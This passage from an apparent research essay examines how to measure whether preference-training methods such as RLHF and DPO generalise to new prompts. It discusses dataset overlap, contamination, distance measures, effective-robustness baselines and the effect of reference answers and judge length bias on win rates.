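The same test prompt can be in distribution for one model in a study and out of distribution for another if the models trained on different data. Janiak and colleagues treat the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts as in-distribution for every method, although their SFT model had not trained on that dataset. Moving the test to BeaverTails, another safety dataset, shifts the DPO model away from the kind of requests it trained on, but the SFT model had trained on neither dataset. The two models' generalisation gaps in safety therefore measure different things. Best-of-16 is a mixed case because its reward model had trained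 on requests like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, but the model writing the answers had not.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with OPT models by applying each split of the Reddit data to both the SFT examples and the preference pairs. In the split by length, the training posts at every stage had fewer than the median of 245 words. Long posts were therefore equally new to the SFT model, the reward model and the RLHF policy, apart from anything learned in pre-training.

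### Overlap and contamination

AlpacaEval may be only partly out of distribution for the models that Kirk and colleagues tested. AlpacaFarm's training prompts came from a variant of Self-Instruct, a procedure in which a language model writes new instructions from a few seed instructions. Self-Instruct is also one of the sources of AlpacaEval's prompts. This is a good reason to check how similar the prompts are before calling the whole set new, but it doesn't prove that they are alike. AlpacaEval drew on evaluation datasets as well as training datasets, and a test prompt that someone wrote by hand may look quite unlike a machine-written one.

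Overlap between test prompts and training data makes generalisation gaps look smaller, along with the differences between methods. Suppose 30% of the test prompts are effectively familiar, so models lose nothing on them. If RLHF's win rate falls by 10 points on the other prompts and SFT's falls by 15, the measured gaps are 7 and 10.5 points, and the difference between the methods shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. Kirk's three methods had similar gaps on AlpacaEval, which could mean that they generalise equally well or that familiar prompts hid part of a difference. Separate win rates for each of AlpacaEval's source datasets would help to distinguish these explanations.

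Whether a test set overlaps with the training data also depends on the model. AlpacaEval includes prompts from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants. Kirk's instruction-following models were not trained on Anthropic's preference data, but the dialogue policies of Zheng and colleagues were, so AlpacaEval would be a less independent test for them. Safety datasets also need to be checked for overlap. Janiak and colleagues credit both PKU-SafeRLHF, their in-distribution safety set, and BeaverTails, their first out-of-distribution one, to teams led by the same researcher, Ji. If the two datasets share prompts or collection methods, comparing results on them shows less about generalisation.

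Contamination, where test prompts or their reference answers appear in the training data, is a more serious problem. Kirk and colleagues generated a new in-distribution test set, which makes a leak unlikely, but a language model following the same procedure can write nearly the same instruction twice. A search for exact matches won't find these near-duplicates. Finding the closest training prompt to each test prompt works better. Outsiders can't run either check when a developer keeps its pre-training data private.

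Contamination in pre-training should distort a comparison less if all the methods start from the same base model, because they all inherit it. Contamination in fine-tuning is a greater risk to the comparison, since one method's training data may include test prompts that another's does not.

### Distance and difficulty

Sequential Instructions has a different weakness, because its prompts may be closer to the training data in vocabulary and style than AlpacaEval's prompts from dialogue datasets are. Kirk and colleagues made them with the same general procedure as the training prompts, but changed the seed instructions and the request to the generating model. They asked text-davinci-003, which also wrote AlpacaFarm's SFT answers, for English instructions with several related steps and answers of fewer than 100 words. The main intended difference from the training prompts is the number of steps.

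Kirk and colleagues treated difficulty as distance when they linked RLHF's advantage on this harder set to larger distribution shifts, but harder prompts are not necessarily further from the training data. A request to translate "good morning" into a language absent from the preference data is new but may be easy for the base model. A difficult logic puzzle can stay difficult for a model trained on a thousand similar ones. Researchers also need a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the scores. If they call a shift large because models do badly on it, they have assumed the link between distance and worse performance that they want to test.

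A method called DISDE, from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), separates three reasons why a model may do worse on new data:

1. The test set contains more of the hard examples that were already common in training.
2. The relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed.
3. The model does badly on examples that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose 10% of the familiar instructions have several steps, and a model wins 60% of comparisons on single-step instructions and 30% on multi-step ones. Its in-distribution win rate is 57%. On a test set of only similar multi-step instructions, its win rate is 30%, which is 27 points lower even though the test contains no new kind of instruction. If it won only 25%, the extra 5-point loss could reflect unfamiliar examples or a changed standard.

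RLHF's smaller loss on Sequential Instructions may therefore mean that it handles multi-step requests better in general, including familiar ones. Comparing the methods on the multi-step prompts in the in-distribution test set would help to test this. If RLHF has the same advantage there, the result is better evidence of skill with multi-step requests than of generalisation.

A full decomposition is harder to apply to prompts. DISDE was demonstrated on tables and images, whereas text must first be turned into numerical representations or interpretable concepts. The related method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also assumes that the training and test inputs overlap. That assumption is least plausible for the prompts that are most clearly new. When no training prompt resembles a test prompt, there is little basis for estimating how difficult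 the test prompt would have been if it were familiar.

### Ways to measure distance

One approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers that an encoder model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers can compare the average embedding of the training prompts with that of the test prompts. For a mixed set such as AlpacaEval, averaging can obscure that some prompts are very close to the training data and others far away. Researchers can detect this variation by measuring the distance from each test prompt to its nearest training prompt. Both measures depend on the encoder, which may place "Summarise this contract" next to "Find the errors in this contract" because they share a topic, although the tasks differ.

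Perplexity measures how poorly a language model $q$ predicts a text of $T$ tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The choice of $q$ determines which stage of training the measure refers to. A base model's perplexity indicates how familiar a prompt is from pre-training, while the perplexity of a model fine-tuned on the preference prompts better indicates how familiar it is from preference training. Unusual names can raise perplexity without changing the task. An instruction written in a language model's plain style may have low perplexity even if it requires an unfamiliar combination of steps.

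Researchers can also train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If the sets are the same size, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference, and accuracy near 100% means the sets differ consistently. However, that difference may be as trivial as a heading that appears in every Reddit post.

A large difference between datasets may also have little effect on the model. In the OPT experiments of Kirk and colleagues, posts from a relationship forum presumably differed from other Reddit posts in ways a classifier could easily detect, but the SFT models performed almost as well on the other forums. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note more generally that detecting a shift does not show how it affects a model. They studied prediction models whose inputs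 can shift because the population has changed or because the software that prepares the data has a fault. The cause of a shift in prompts can be similarly unclear. If prompts become longer, users may be asking for more, or the application may have started to insert a longer template. And when only the preference standard changes, any distance measured from the prompts alone will be zero.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, define natural prompt distribution shift as a measurable change in what users ask after deployment, relative to the prompts in instruction fine-tuning. This definition specifies the training stage, which a claim about "new prompts" leaves open. They use several measures of shift together, and their framework, LENS, separately measures how much performance drops on the shifted prompts. They still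 describe distribution shift in large collections of text as "not trivial to define or measure".

### Shifts that researchers construct

Researchers who create a shift themselves know what they changed. Jian and Yang (2026) did this in *TPO* to test a variant of DPO that prepares a policy for differences between training and deployment. TPO minimises the worst loss over a range of nearby distributions instead of the average loss on the training pairs. It gives more weight to groups of data with high losses, slightly alters the prompt embeddings, and allows that some people might reverse a preference label.

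The treatment of labels has a simple form. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and let $\rho$ be the largest probability of a reversed label that the method allows for. The worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,\max(m,0)$$

With $\rho = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. With $\rho$ between 0 and ½, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ (2.2 for $\rho = 0.1$), so training no longer pushes the policy towards complete certainty about each label.

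Jian and Yang built their test from short English social-media posts with emotion labels. Each prompt is the first four tokens of a post, and a fine-tuned model writes eight continuations. A reward model scores the anger and fear in each continuation, and the training standard weights anger at 0.2 and fear at 0.8. The continuation with the highest combined score becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. Jian and Yang then constructed four shifts. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion.

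| Test set | Change from training | DPO, Qwen | TPO, Qwen | DPO, Llama | TPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | None | 86.87 | 86.95 | 88.75 | 90.57 |
| Group | Six clusters get equal shares instead of 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% | 81.80 | 84.61 | 88.23 | 89.11 |
| Prompt | A synonym replaces at most one word | 83.17 | 85.47 | 87.81 | 89.14 |
| Preference | The weight of anger rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 82.93 | 85.44 | 86.91 | 88.25 |
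| Combined | All three changes | 82.60 | 85.25 | 87.44 | 88.31 |

Even in this test, where the researchers controlled each kind of shift, combining the shifts did not produce a larger loss with DPO. Both models were slightly more accurate under the combined shift than under the worst single shift.

The preference shift swaps the weights of anger and fear, but it is milder than that suggests. DPO loses less than four points on Qwen and less than two on Llama, possibly because a continuation with neither emotion scores badly under both sets of weights. If Jian and Yang chose the test pairs as they had chosen the training pairs, by taking the best and worst continuations under the current weights, the answers changed along with the weights.

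The benchmark is much less realistic than a natural test. Four tokens are barely enough for a request, and the synonym replacements cover only six words, such as "happy" and "afraid". The benchmark also favours TPO, because the three basic shifts match the three parts of TPO and the method was designed for exactly these changes. Jian and Yang acknowledge that altering embeddings may not capture every way real prompts vary. Their framework also keeps the distribution of answer pairs fixed, because a DPO dataset is collected in advance, so it leaves out the shift that occurs when the trained policy writes its own answers.

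Their other results give some reason for caution about such benchmarks, because the clear ranking from the constructed shifts did not hold on public benchmarks. Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preference data, had the worst average rank on the emotion data for both models. But when Jian and Yang trained the Llama model on a general preference dataset and tested it on six public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, Dr.DPO had the highest average, 28.95, ahead of TPO with 28.77 and DPO with 28.30. These differences are very small, however, and the public benchmarks measure correct answers instead of preferences.

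### Describing the shift in a paper

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers with 619 generalisation experiments and proposed that researchers include an evaluation card in each new paper. On the card they mark the motivation for the test, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, the source of the shift, and its locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which it occurs. The types of shift are covariate, label, full (a change in both the inputs and the labels given those inputs) and assumed. Cards for some of the tests above might include these entries:

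| Test | Type of generalisation | Type of shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news | Domain | Full or covariate | Naturally occurring |
| Short to long Reddit posts | Robustness | Covariate | Natural data, partitioned |
| AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval | Domain | Assumed | Generated training prompts, collected test prompts |
| AlpacaFarm to Sequential Instructions | Compositional | Assumed | Fully generated |
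| Jian and Yang's preference shift | Robustness | Label, possibly full | Generated |

Some of these entries are debatable, but a card makes the researchers' choice visible. "Assumed" is the right entry for AlpacaEval until someone compares its prompts with the training prompts. The locus in every row is between the fine-tuning data and the test data, which is too coarse a description for preference training. A paper on alignment methods should also state where the prompts for SFT, the reward model and the policy came from, and whether anyone checked them for overlap with the test set. Readers could then see that the safety prompts of Janiak and colleagues were in distribution for some of the models and out of distribution for others.

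Developers may reply that they need only a realistic new test set, not a theory of distance. If method M wins on 1,000 recent requests from a product's own users, and no model in the comparison was trained on those requests, the developer has a good reason to release the model trained with M. That decision depends little on whether the requests were distant, difficult or both, and a sample of real requests informs it much better than four-token prompts with synonyms.

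This result shows that M serves these users better, but a conclusion that M generalises better is meant to apply to developers with other users and other training data too. A company whose preference data already cover most of those requests can't tell whether M would keep its lead unless it knows which requests were new to M. The first developer will eventually have the same problem because, as Seegmiller and Preum point out, users' prompts change considerably over time. Once the requests have changed, the old win rate is a poor guide unless someone recorded how the old sample differed from the training data.

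## Higher scores on new prompts versus smaller losses from old to new

A method can win on a well-chosen set of new prompts because it produces a better assistant that would win by just as much on familiar prompts. The second premise of the inference rules this out by requiring M's advantage to lie in generalisation and not only in overall performance. Checking the premise requires comparing a model's results on new prompts with its results on familiar ones. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two models differently.

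Researchers sometimes define generalisation one way and measure it another. Zheng and colleagues define it as "consistent performance in both seen and unseen situations", but their evidence on unfamiliar prompts is win rates against rival methods. Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, wanted a fine-tuned model to keep its performance when the prompts change. They trained on one preference dataset, tested on two others, and reported that the robust versions of RLHF and DPO performed better on those two. A model can score higher than its rival on new datasets even if its own score fell further from the training dataset to the new ones.

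### Two models, five measures

Let $s_{\mathrm{ID}}$ be a model's win rate against reference answers on familiar prompts, and $s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ its win rate on new ones. Absolute OOD performance is $s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$, and the generalisation gap, $s_{\mathrm{ID}} - s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$, is the number of points lost. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists these two as separate metrics. Relative retention, $s_{\mathrm{OOD}}/s_{\mathrm{ID}}$, is the share of the familiar score that remains. One can also measure how much the failure rate, $1-s$, grows, or convert both win rates to log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and subtract.

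Suppose model A falls from 40% to 30% and model B from 80% to 70%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute OOD performance | 30% | 70% | B |
| Generalisation gap | 10 points | 10 points | Equal |
| Relative retention | 75% | 87.5% | B |
| Growth in failures | One sixth (60% to 70%) | One half (20% to 30%) | A |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.54 | A |

B is the better model on both sets of prompts, but whether it also generalises better depends on the measure. Relative retention favours strong models, because a ten-point drop is a smaller share of 80 than of 40. Growth in failures favours weak models, because they had more failures to begin with and the same drop adds proportionally fewer. Which of these two a researcher reports depends partly on whether she counts wins or losses. The gap and the log-odds loss are the same size either way.

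Log-odds also suit preference data because they are the scale of the Bradley–Terry model. If a policy's answers lead the reference answers by $d$ points of reward on every prompt, its win rate is $\sigma(d)$, whose log-odds are $d$. Real leads vary from prompt to prompt, so the log-odds of an observed win rate only roughly summarise the average lead.

The scale matters because the reference answers change with the prompts. Suppose the references for the new prompts are half a point better on the Bradley–Terry scale, while the models' own answers are as good as before. A's win rate then falls from 40% to 29% and B's from 80% to 71%, so the gap is 11 points for A and 9 for B. A third model that started at 95% would fall only to 92%. Judged by the gap, the strongest model generalises best, although no model's answers got worse. In log-odds, all three fall by 0.5, so the change in the references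 cancels when we compare them. This problem could arise in any test that moves from Reddit posts to news, since the reference summaries come from different datasets.

For some purposes, the increase in the failure rate is still the right measure. If a model responds safely to 99% of familiar harmful prompts and 98% of new ones, its score falls by one point, to about 99% of what it was, but it gives harmful answers twice as often.

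All these measures agree when two models have the same score on familiar prompts, because then only their scores on new prompts can differ. Researchers can arrange this by choosing checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) with matching win rates on familiar prompts. It happened by chance in the 25-prompt check by Kirk and colleagues, where GPT-4 gave RLHF and SFT the same win rate on Reddit posts.

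The measures can also agree even when the methods start from different scores. In the comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO's score fell from about 61% on Reddit posts to 36% on news, and PPO's fell from about 57% to 26%. DPO lost fewer points (25 against 31) and retained more of its score (59% against 46%). Its failure rate also grew proportionally less, and it lost about 1.0 in log-odds against 1.3 for PPO. DPO's lead in log-odds was 0.17 on Reddit posts and 0.47 on news. If leads carry over unchanged on this scale, the lead on Reddit posts accounts for only about a third of the lead on news. This supports the second premise better than the ten-point lead on news does alone, but it has no bearing on the other premises.

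### When the opponent gets worse

Kirk and colleagues applied a simple rule to their head-to-head comparisons: when the prompts change from familiar to new, "the model whose winrate increases generalises better". On the Bradley–Terry scale the head-to-head win rate of a method $M$ against an opponent $O$ is

$$h = \sigma(q_M - q_O)$$

where $q_M$ and $q_O$ stand for the quality of their answers. The rate rises if $M$ improves, but it also rises if $O$ deteriorates more than $M$ does. Suppose the two are equal on familiar prompts, and on new ones $M$ loses 0.4 and $O$ loses 1.4. $M$'s win rate climbs from 50% to 73% while its answers get worse.

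The formula implies that model B beats model A 85.7% of the time on familiar prompts and 84.5% on new ones. A therefore generalises slightly better by Kirk's rule, and also in log-odds.

On AlpacaEval, Kirk and colleagues found that the head-to-head win rate rose even though the gaps were equal. They thought the equal gaps might reflect either similar generalisation or a deficiency of the metric. Arithmetic alone can also produce this pattern. If one model falls from 40% to 30% against the reference and another from 30% to 20%, both lose ten points, but the stronger model's implied win rate over the weaker one rises from 60.9% to 63.2%. Above 50%, equal gaps instead imply that the stronger model's lead shrinks.

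When $M$'s score rises because $O$ got worse, the rise still shows that $M$ generalised better than $O$, provided $O$ really lost more than $M$. It doesn't show that $M$ lost little, or that $M$ would also gain on other opponents. Checking whether $M$ lost little requires a fixed reference or several opponents.

On news summaries, Zheng and colleagues' method lost far less often to PPO without a KL penalty, but its share of wins against SFT and DPO slipped. If its own summaries had held up unusually well, its record should have improved against every opponent. More likely, PPO without the penalty got much worse, since it could learn whatever the reward model scored highly on Reddit posts, whether or not this suited news.

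The new method would rank above both versions of PPO in generalisation, and slightly below SFT and DPO, if Kirk's rule were applied strictly to the news summaries. The shares of ties also changed, so this ranking is uncertain. Comparing PPO without the penalty to SFT, on both the posts and the articles, would show how much the opponent's performance had dropped.

### Performance beyond what familiar scores predict

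The same problem arose earlier in image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) objected that researchers usually claimed a gain in robustness because accuracy on a shifted test set had risen. They gave the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five. Accuracy on the original set is a confounder, because models that do better on it tend to do better on other sets too.

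Their solution was to establish how well a model with a given familiar accuracy normally does on the shifted set. They took 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted each model's accuracy on the usual test images against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the original procedure. After a logit transformation of both axes, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but by a predictable amount. The line gives a baseline $\beta$ for any familiar accuracy $x$:

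$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

The fit determines the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual accuracy on the shifted set and the baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. It does as well on new images as its accuracy on familiar images predicts, however high that accuracy is. A model above the line does better than predicted, which is the kind of advantage the second premise requires.

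A model can have positive effective robustness even if it is less accurate than an ordinary model on both familiar and new images. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when an intervention is applied to a model. Some of the models they tested had been trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But where the researchers could compare them with ordinary models of the same design, the special training had lowered accuracy on this test by an average of 8.5 points. Accuracy on familiar images had fallen even more, which put the models above the line. Taori and colleagues say that a useful method has to raise both effective and relative robustness.

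Effective robustness suits win rates better than one might expect. If the reference answers are better on the new prompts, every model's win rate falls, including those of the models that define the baseline. The baseline therefore falls too, so comparing a model with it removes much of the effect of the better reference answers.

### Fitting the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely such lines occur, using more than 3,000 models. They trained each one independently on data from one source, then tested it on one set from that source and one from a different source. The models varied in architecture, amount of training data, optimisation algorithm and random seed. They plotted each model's two scores as a point on probit-transformed axes. The probit is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and behaves much like the logit.

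The table shows some of their fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Familiar images and shift | $R^2$ | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) to a reproduction, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects to new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
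| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pre-trained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Older theory gave no reason to expect such regularity. It only limits the difference between a model's accuracy on familiar and new data by a distance between the two datasets, so models with equal accuracy on familiar data could differ widely on new data. In most of these experiments, such models had similar accuracy on new data. Tuning a model, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source almost always moved it along the line.

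RLHF raises the win rate on familiar prompts. If assistants' win rates on new prompts rise predictably with their win rates on familiar ones, RLHF would raise both even if reinforcement learning did nothing for generalisation itself. Part of what looks like better generalisation may therefore reflect the higher win rate on familiar prompts, and better SFT data might have had the same effect.

The number of models a fit needs depends on how widely their familiar scores are spread and how closely they follow a line. Two models always lie on a line, so a comparison of SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF can't establish a baseline. Models A and B show how much the slope matters. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, the baseline predicts 28.8% for A and 70.8% for B, so A is 1.2 points above the line and B is 0.8 below it. With $w = 0.9$ and $b = -0.4$, the predictions are 31.8% and 70.0%, so A is 1.8 points below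 the line and B is on it. This modest change in the slope reverses the ranking, and a handful of models with similar scores could not determine the slope that precisely.

For RLHF and SFT, the natural baseline would be a set of SFT models that vary in size, in how long they train and in how much of the data they use. Their win rates on familiar prompts would need to cover the range that the RLHF models reach, because otherwise the comparison would rest on extrapolating the SFT line. Researchers could then check whether the RLHF models lie above that line.

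That extension can be badly wrong. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that other researchers chose because a particular model misclassified them, produces a bend instead of a straight line. Models weaker than that model score close to chance, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. Prompts chosen because one assistant failed on them might produce a similar bend.

In other cases, scores on familiar data predict scores on new data too poorly for a fitted line to be useful. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from another hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar images, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained large even when the researchers averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, so a residual of ten points means little here.

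### Models with different training data

A baseline also assumes that the familiar test set is equally familiar to all the models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined a case where it isn't, comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. ImageNetV2 was the new test. The YFCC models generally lay on the higher line and seemed more robust when the familiar test used ImageNet images, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it used YFCC images.

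The reversal has a simple cause. A model does worse on a "familiar" test that doesn't match its training data, and a low familiar score makes for a low prediction on the new test. The model then exceeds that prediction without being especially robust. Shi and colleagues proposed to predict the new score from two familiar scores, $x$ and $y$, one for each source of training data:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

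The baseline is now a plane that predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One experiment fitted it to 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. The ImageNet models had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 when the baseline used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, but 0.6 points when it used both. The method assumes that the two sources of training data are close to each other compared with the new test, and each additional source requires more models.

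Alignment methods often differ in their training data in this way. If the SFT model of Janiak and colleagues scored lower on PKU-SafeRLHF because it had not trained on such requests, its score had less room to fall on the next safety dataset, and both its gap and its effective robustness would make it seem to generalise better than it does. Following Shi and colleagues, one would test every model on both AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and use both scores to predict its score on the next dataset.

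### Lines that may signal a poor test

Miller and colleagues took the lines as an encouraging sign that improving performance on familiar data reliably improves it elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, saw them as a sign of a possible flaw in the benchmarks. Many benchmarks are meant to detect models that rely on spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. This shortcut raises accuracy when cows stand on grass and lowers it when they don't. If the shortcut fails on a test's new images, models that rely on it more should do better on familiar images and worse on new ones, so a strong positive line suggests that the test doesn't make the shortcut fail.

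Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a distribution shift can reveal whether models rely on spurious features. They proved that, under these conditions, models' accuracy on the old and new distributions should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most leading benchmarks it does. They recommend testing instead on datasets where a natural intervention, such as a pandemic, changes the relation between a shortcut and the right answer.

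For an assistant, the shortcut could be length. If judges favour long answers on both the familiar and the new prompts, a model that has learned little more than to write longer answers will gain on both. Across models that differ in wordiness, scores on the new prompts will closely track scores on the familiar ones. Only prompts for which people want short answers could reveal that the models depend on length.

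Averaging can also produce a line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for coherent groups of examples that don't follow the line. The method found such groups in widely used benchmarks. AlpacaEval combines prompts from several sources, so a positive line over the whole set could hide one kind of request on which the models with the best scores on familiar prompts do worse.

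Noise is another reason not to assume that the line holds for preference data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data, combined with nuisance features that carry no information about the right answer, can make the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data negative. Their proof covers linear classifiers. Preference labels are noisy too, but that isn't enough to conclude that the correlation is negative for assistants.

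Effective robustness is still useful despite these criticisms. If a test resembles what users will ask, a positive trend line predicts well how an improved model will serve them, even if the model relies on shortcuts. But if every shortcut still works on the benchmark, scoring above the line is poor evidence that a method has taught the model what people value in an answer.

### Lines for language models

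No published study appears to have fitted such a line for assistants trained on preferences, although work from 2025 and 2026 comes close in several ways.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others. The pre-training data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. A baseline for assistants should therefore probably include only models with the same pre-training data. Otherwise a method could appear above the trend line because its base model had different pre-training data. But these results concern prediction loss, and preference training may change win rates in ways that prediction loss does not capture.

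The closest relative of effective robustness for fine-tuned language models comes from Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to decide how two sentences are logically related. During each training run they tested a series of checkpoints on one familiar dataset and seven unfamiliar ones. For each unfamiliar dataset they fitted a curve that predicts its score from the familiar score, and kept the residuals:

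$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\big(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}\big)$$

Here $s_t^d$ is the score of checkpoint $t$ on dataset $d$, and $f^d$ is the fitted curve. The residual is positive when the checkpoint does better on that dataset than expected from its score on familiar data. If there were a single ability to generalise, a checkpoint with a positive residual on one unfamiliar dataset should tend to have positive residuals on the others.

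The study found no such tendency. Some pairs of datasets had positively correlated residuals for one model and negatively correlated ones for another, and the pattern was no clearer in larger models. The claim that M generalises better than M′ may therefore be incomplete unless it specifies a test set, even after properly controlling for performance on familiar data. However, the study covers a single classification task with few training examples, and it compares checkpoints within a run instead of alignment methods. It therefore suggests a possible problem for preference training but doesn't demonstrate one.

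Studies of preference training still compare too few models to establish a baseline. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) plots five fine-tuning methods on mathematics and coding benchmarks under distribution shift. A line fitted to five points would have a very uncertain slope, especially if one of the five methods is the one under test. Training dozens of SFT models as a baseline takes much more compute for a language model than for a small image classifier. That may be why nobody has done it, though using small models and partial training runs would reduce the compute needed.

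### Choosing a method and explaining its lead

Someone choosing a method often doesn't need to know how much its score drops from old prompts to new ones. If RLHF gives better answers than SFT to the requests that users will send, a developer with only these two options should use RLHF, whether its score fell five points or 15 from the training prompts. A small gap can also be misleading, because a model that is equally bad on all prompts has no gap. The conciseness results of Janiak and colleagues showed that wordy answers to familiar prompts can even make the gap negative. Kirk and colleagues therefore had good reason to stress that RLHF performed best in absolute terms.

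Using a fitted line to control for performance on old prompts does not penalise a method for improving answers to old and new prompts alike. One might object that if RLHF does this, the control subtracts a real improvement just because it also appears on old prompts. But RLHF would then get an effective robustness of zero, not a negative value, and its higher score on new prompts could still be reported.

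If RLHF lies on the SFT line, its win rate on new prompts is not evidence of a special ability to generalise. Other ways of reaching the same win rate on familiar prompts, such as better demonstrations, should then produce the same win rate on new ones and may be cheaper. If RLHF lies above the line, an SFT model with an equal score on familiar prompts would still serve users worse on unfamiliar ones. Scores on familiar prompts alone would not reveal this reason to use reinforcement learning.

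## Whether the judge measures the same thing on new prompts

A model that scores above the SFT line may answer new prompts unusually well, or the judge may like its answers for some other reason. Comparing familiar with new prompts therefore requires the third premise of the inference, that the judge is as valid on the new prompts as on the familiar ones. A win rate also depends on more than the model's own answers. As a rough approximation,

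$$w = \sigma\big((q_M - q_R) + b\,(\ell_M - \ell_R)\big)$$

Here $q_M$ and $q_R$ are the quality of the model's answers and the reference answers, and $\ell_M$ and $\ell_R$ are their lengths. The coefficient $b$ is the judge's bias towards length, beyond what length adds to quality. Headings, lists and a confident tone could each have a similar term. A new test set can change $q_R$, $\ell_R$ and $b$, and any of these shifts changes a model's win rate even if its answers are as good as before.

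### Better or worse reference answers

Suppose an RLHF model beats the reference summary on 40% of Reddit posts and an SFT model does so on 30%. Suppose also that both models summarise news exactly as well as posts, and that only the quality of the references differs between Reddit and news, by 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

| News references | RLHF win rate on news | RLHF gap | SFT win rate on news | SFT gap |
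|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points worse | 49.9% | −9.9 | 39.0% | −9.0 |
| Equally good | 40.0% | 0 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 0.4 points better | 30.9% | 9.1 | 22.3% | 7.7 |

Both methods appear to improve on unfamiliar prompts when the references are worse. RLHF then has the more favourable gap, but SFT has it when the references are better.

It is hard to tell which row describes the real datasets. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected the Reddit comparisons that Kirk and colleagues later used for their reward model. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its CNN/DailyMail reference summary, which suggests that these references are weak. But journalists put the main facts first, so an article's opening is an unusually good summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model clearly beat the Reddit references but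 only came close to matching the news references. Either the news references are better than the Reddit ones, or the model summarises news less well.

Length also complicates the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and models trained on them wrote news summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news. Kirk and colleagues used the same filtered data, so their models probably wrote short news summaries too. A judge biased towards longer summaries would then score all three methods lower on news. Part of that drop would be justified, since ratings of the news summaries rose with length and a very short summary leaves things out. Stiennon and colleagues avoided the reference problem on news by asking labellers to rate each summary on a seven-point scale, which doesn't require a second summary for comparison. However, labellers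 may use the scale differently for posts and for articles.

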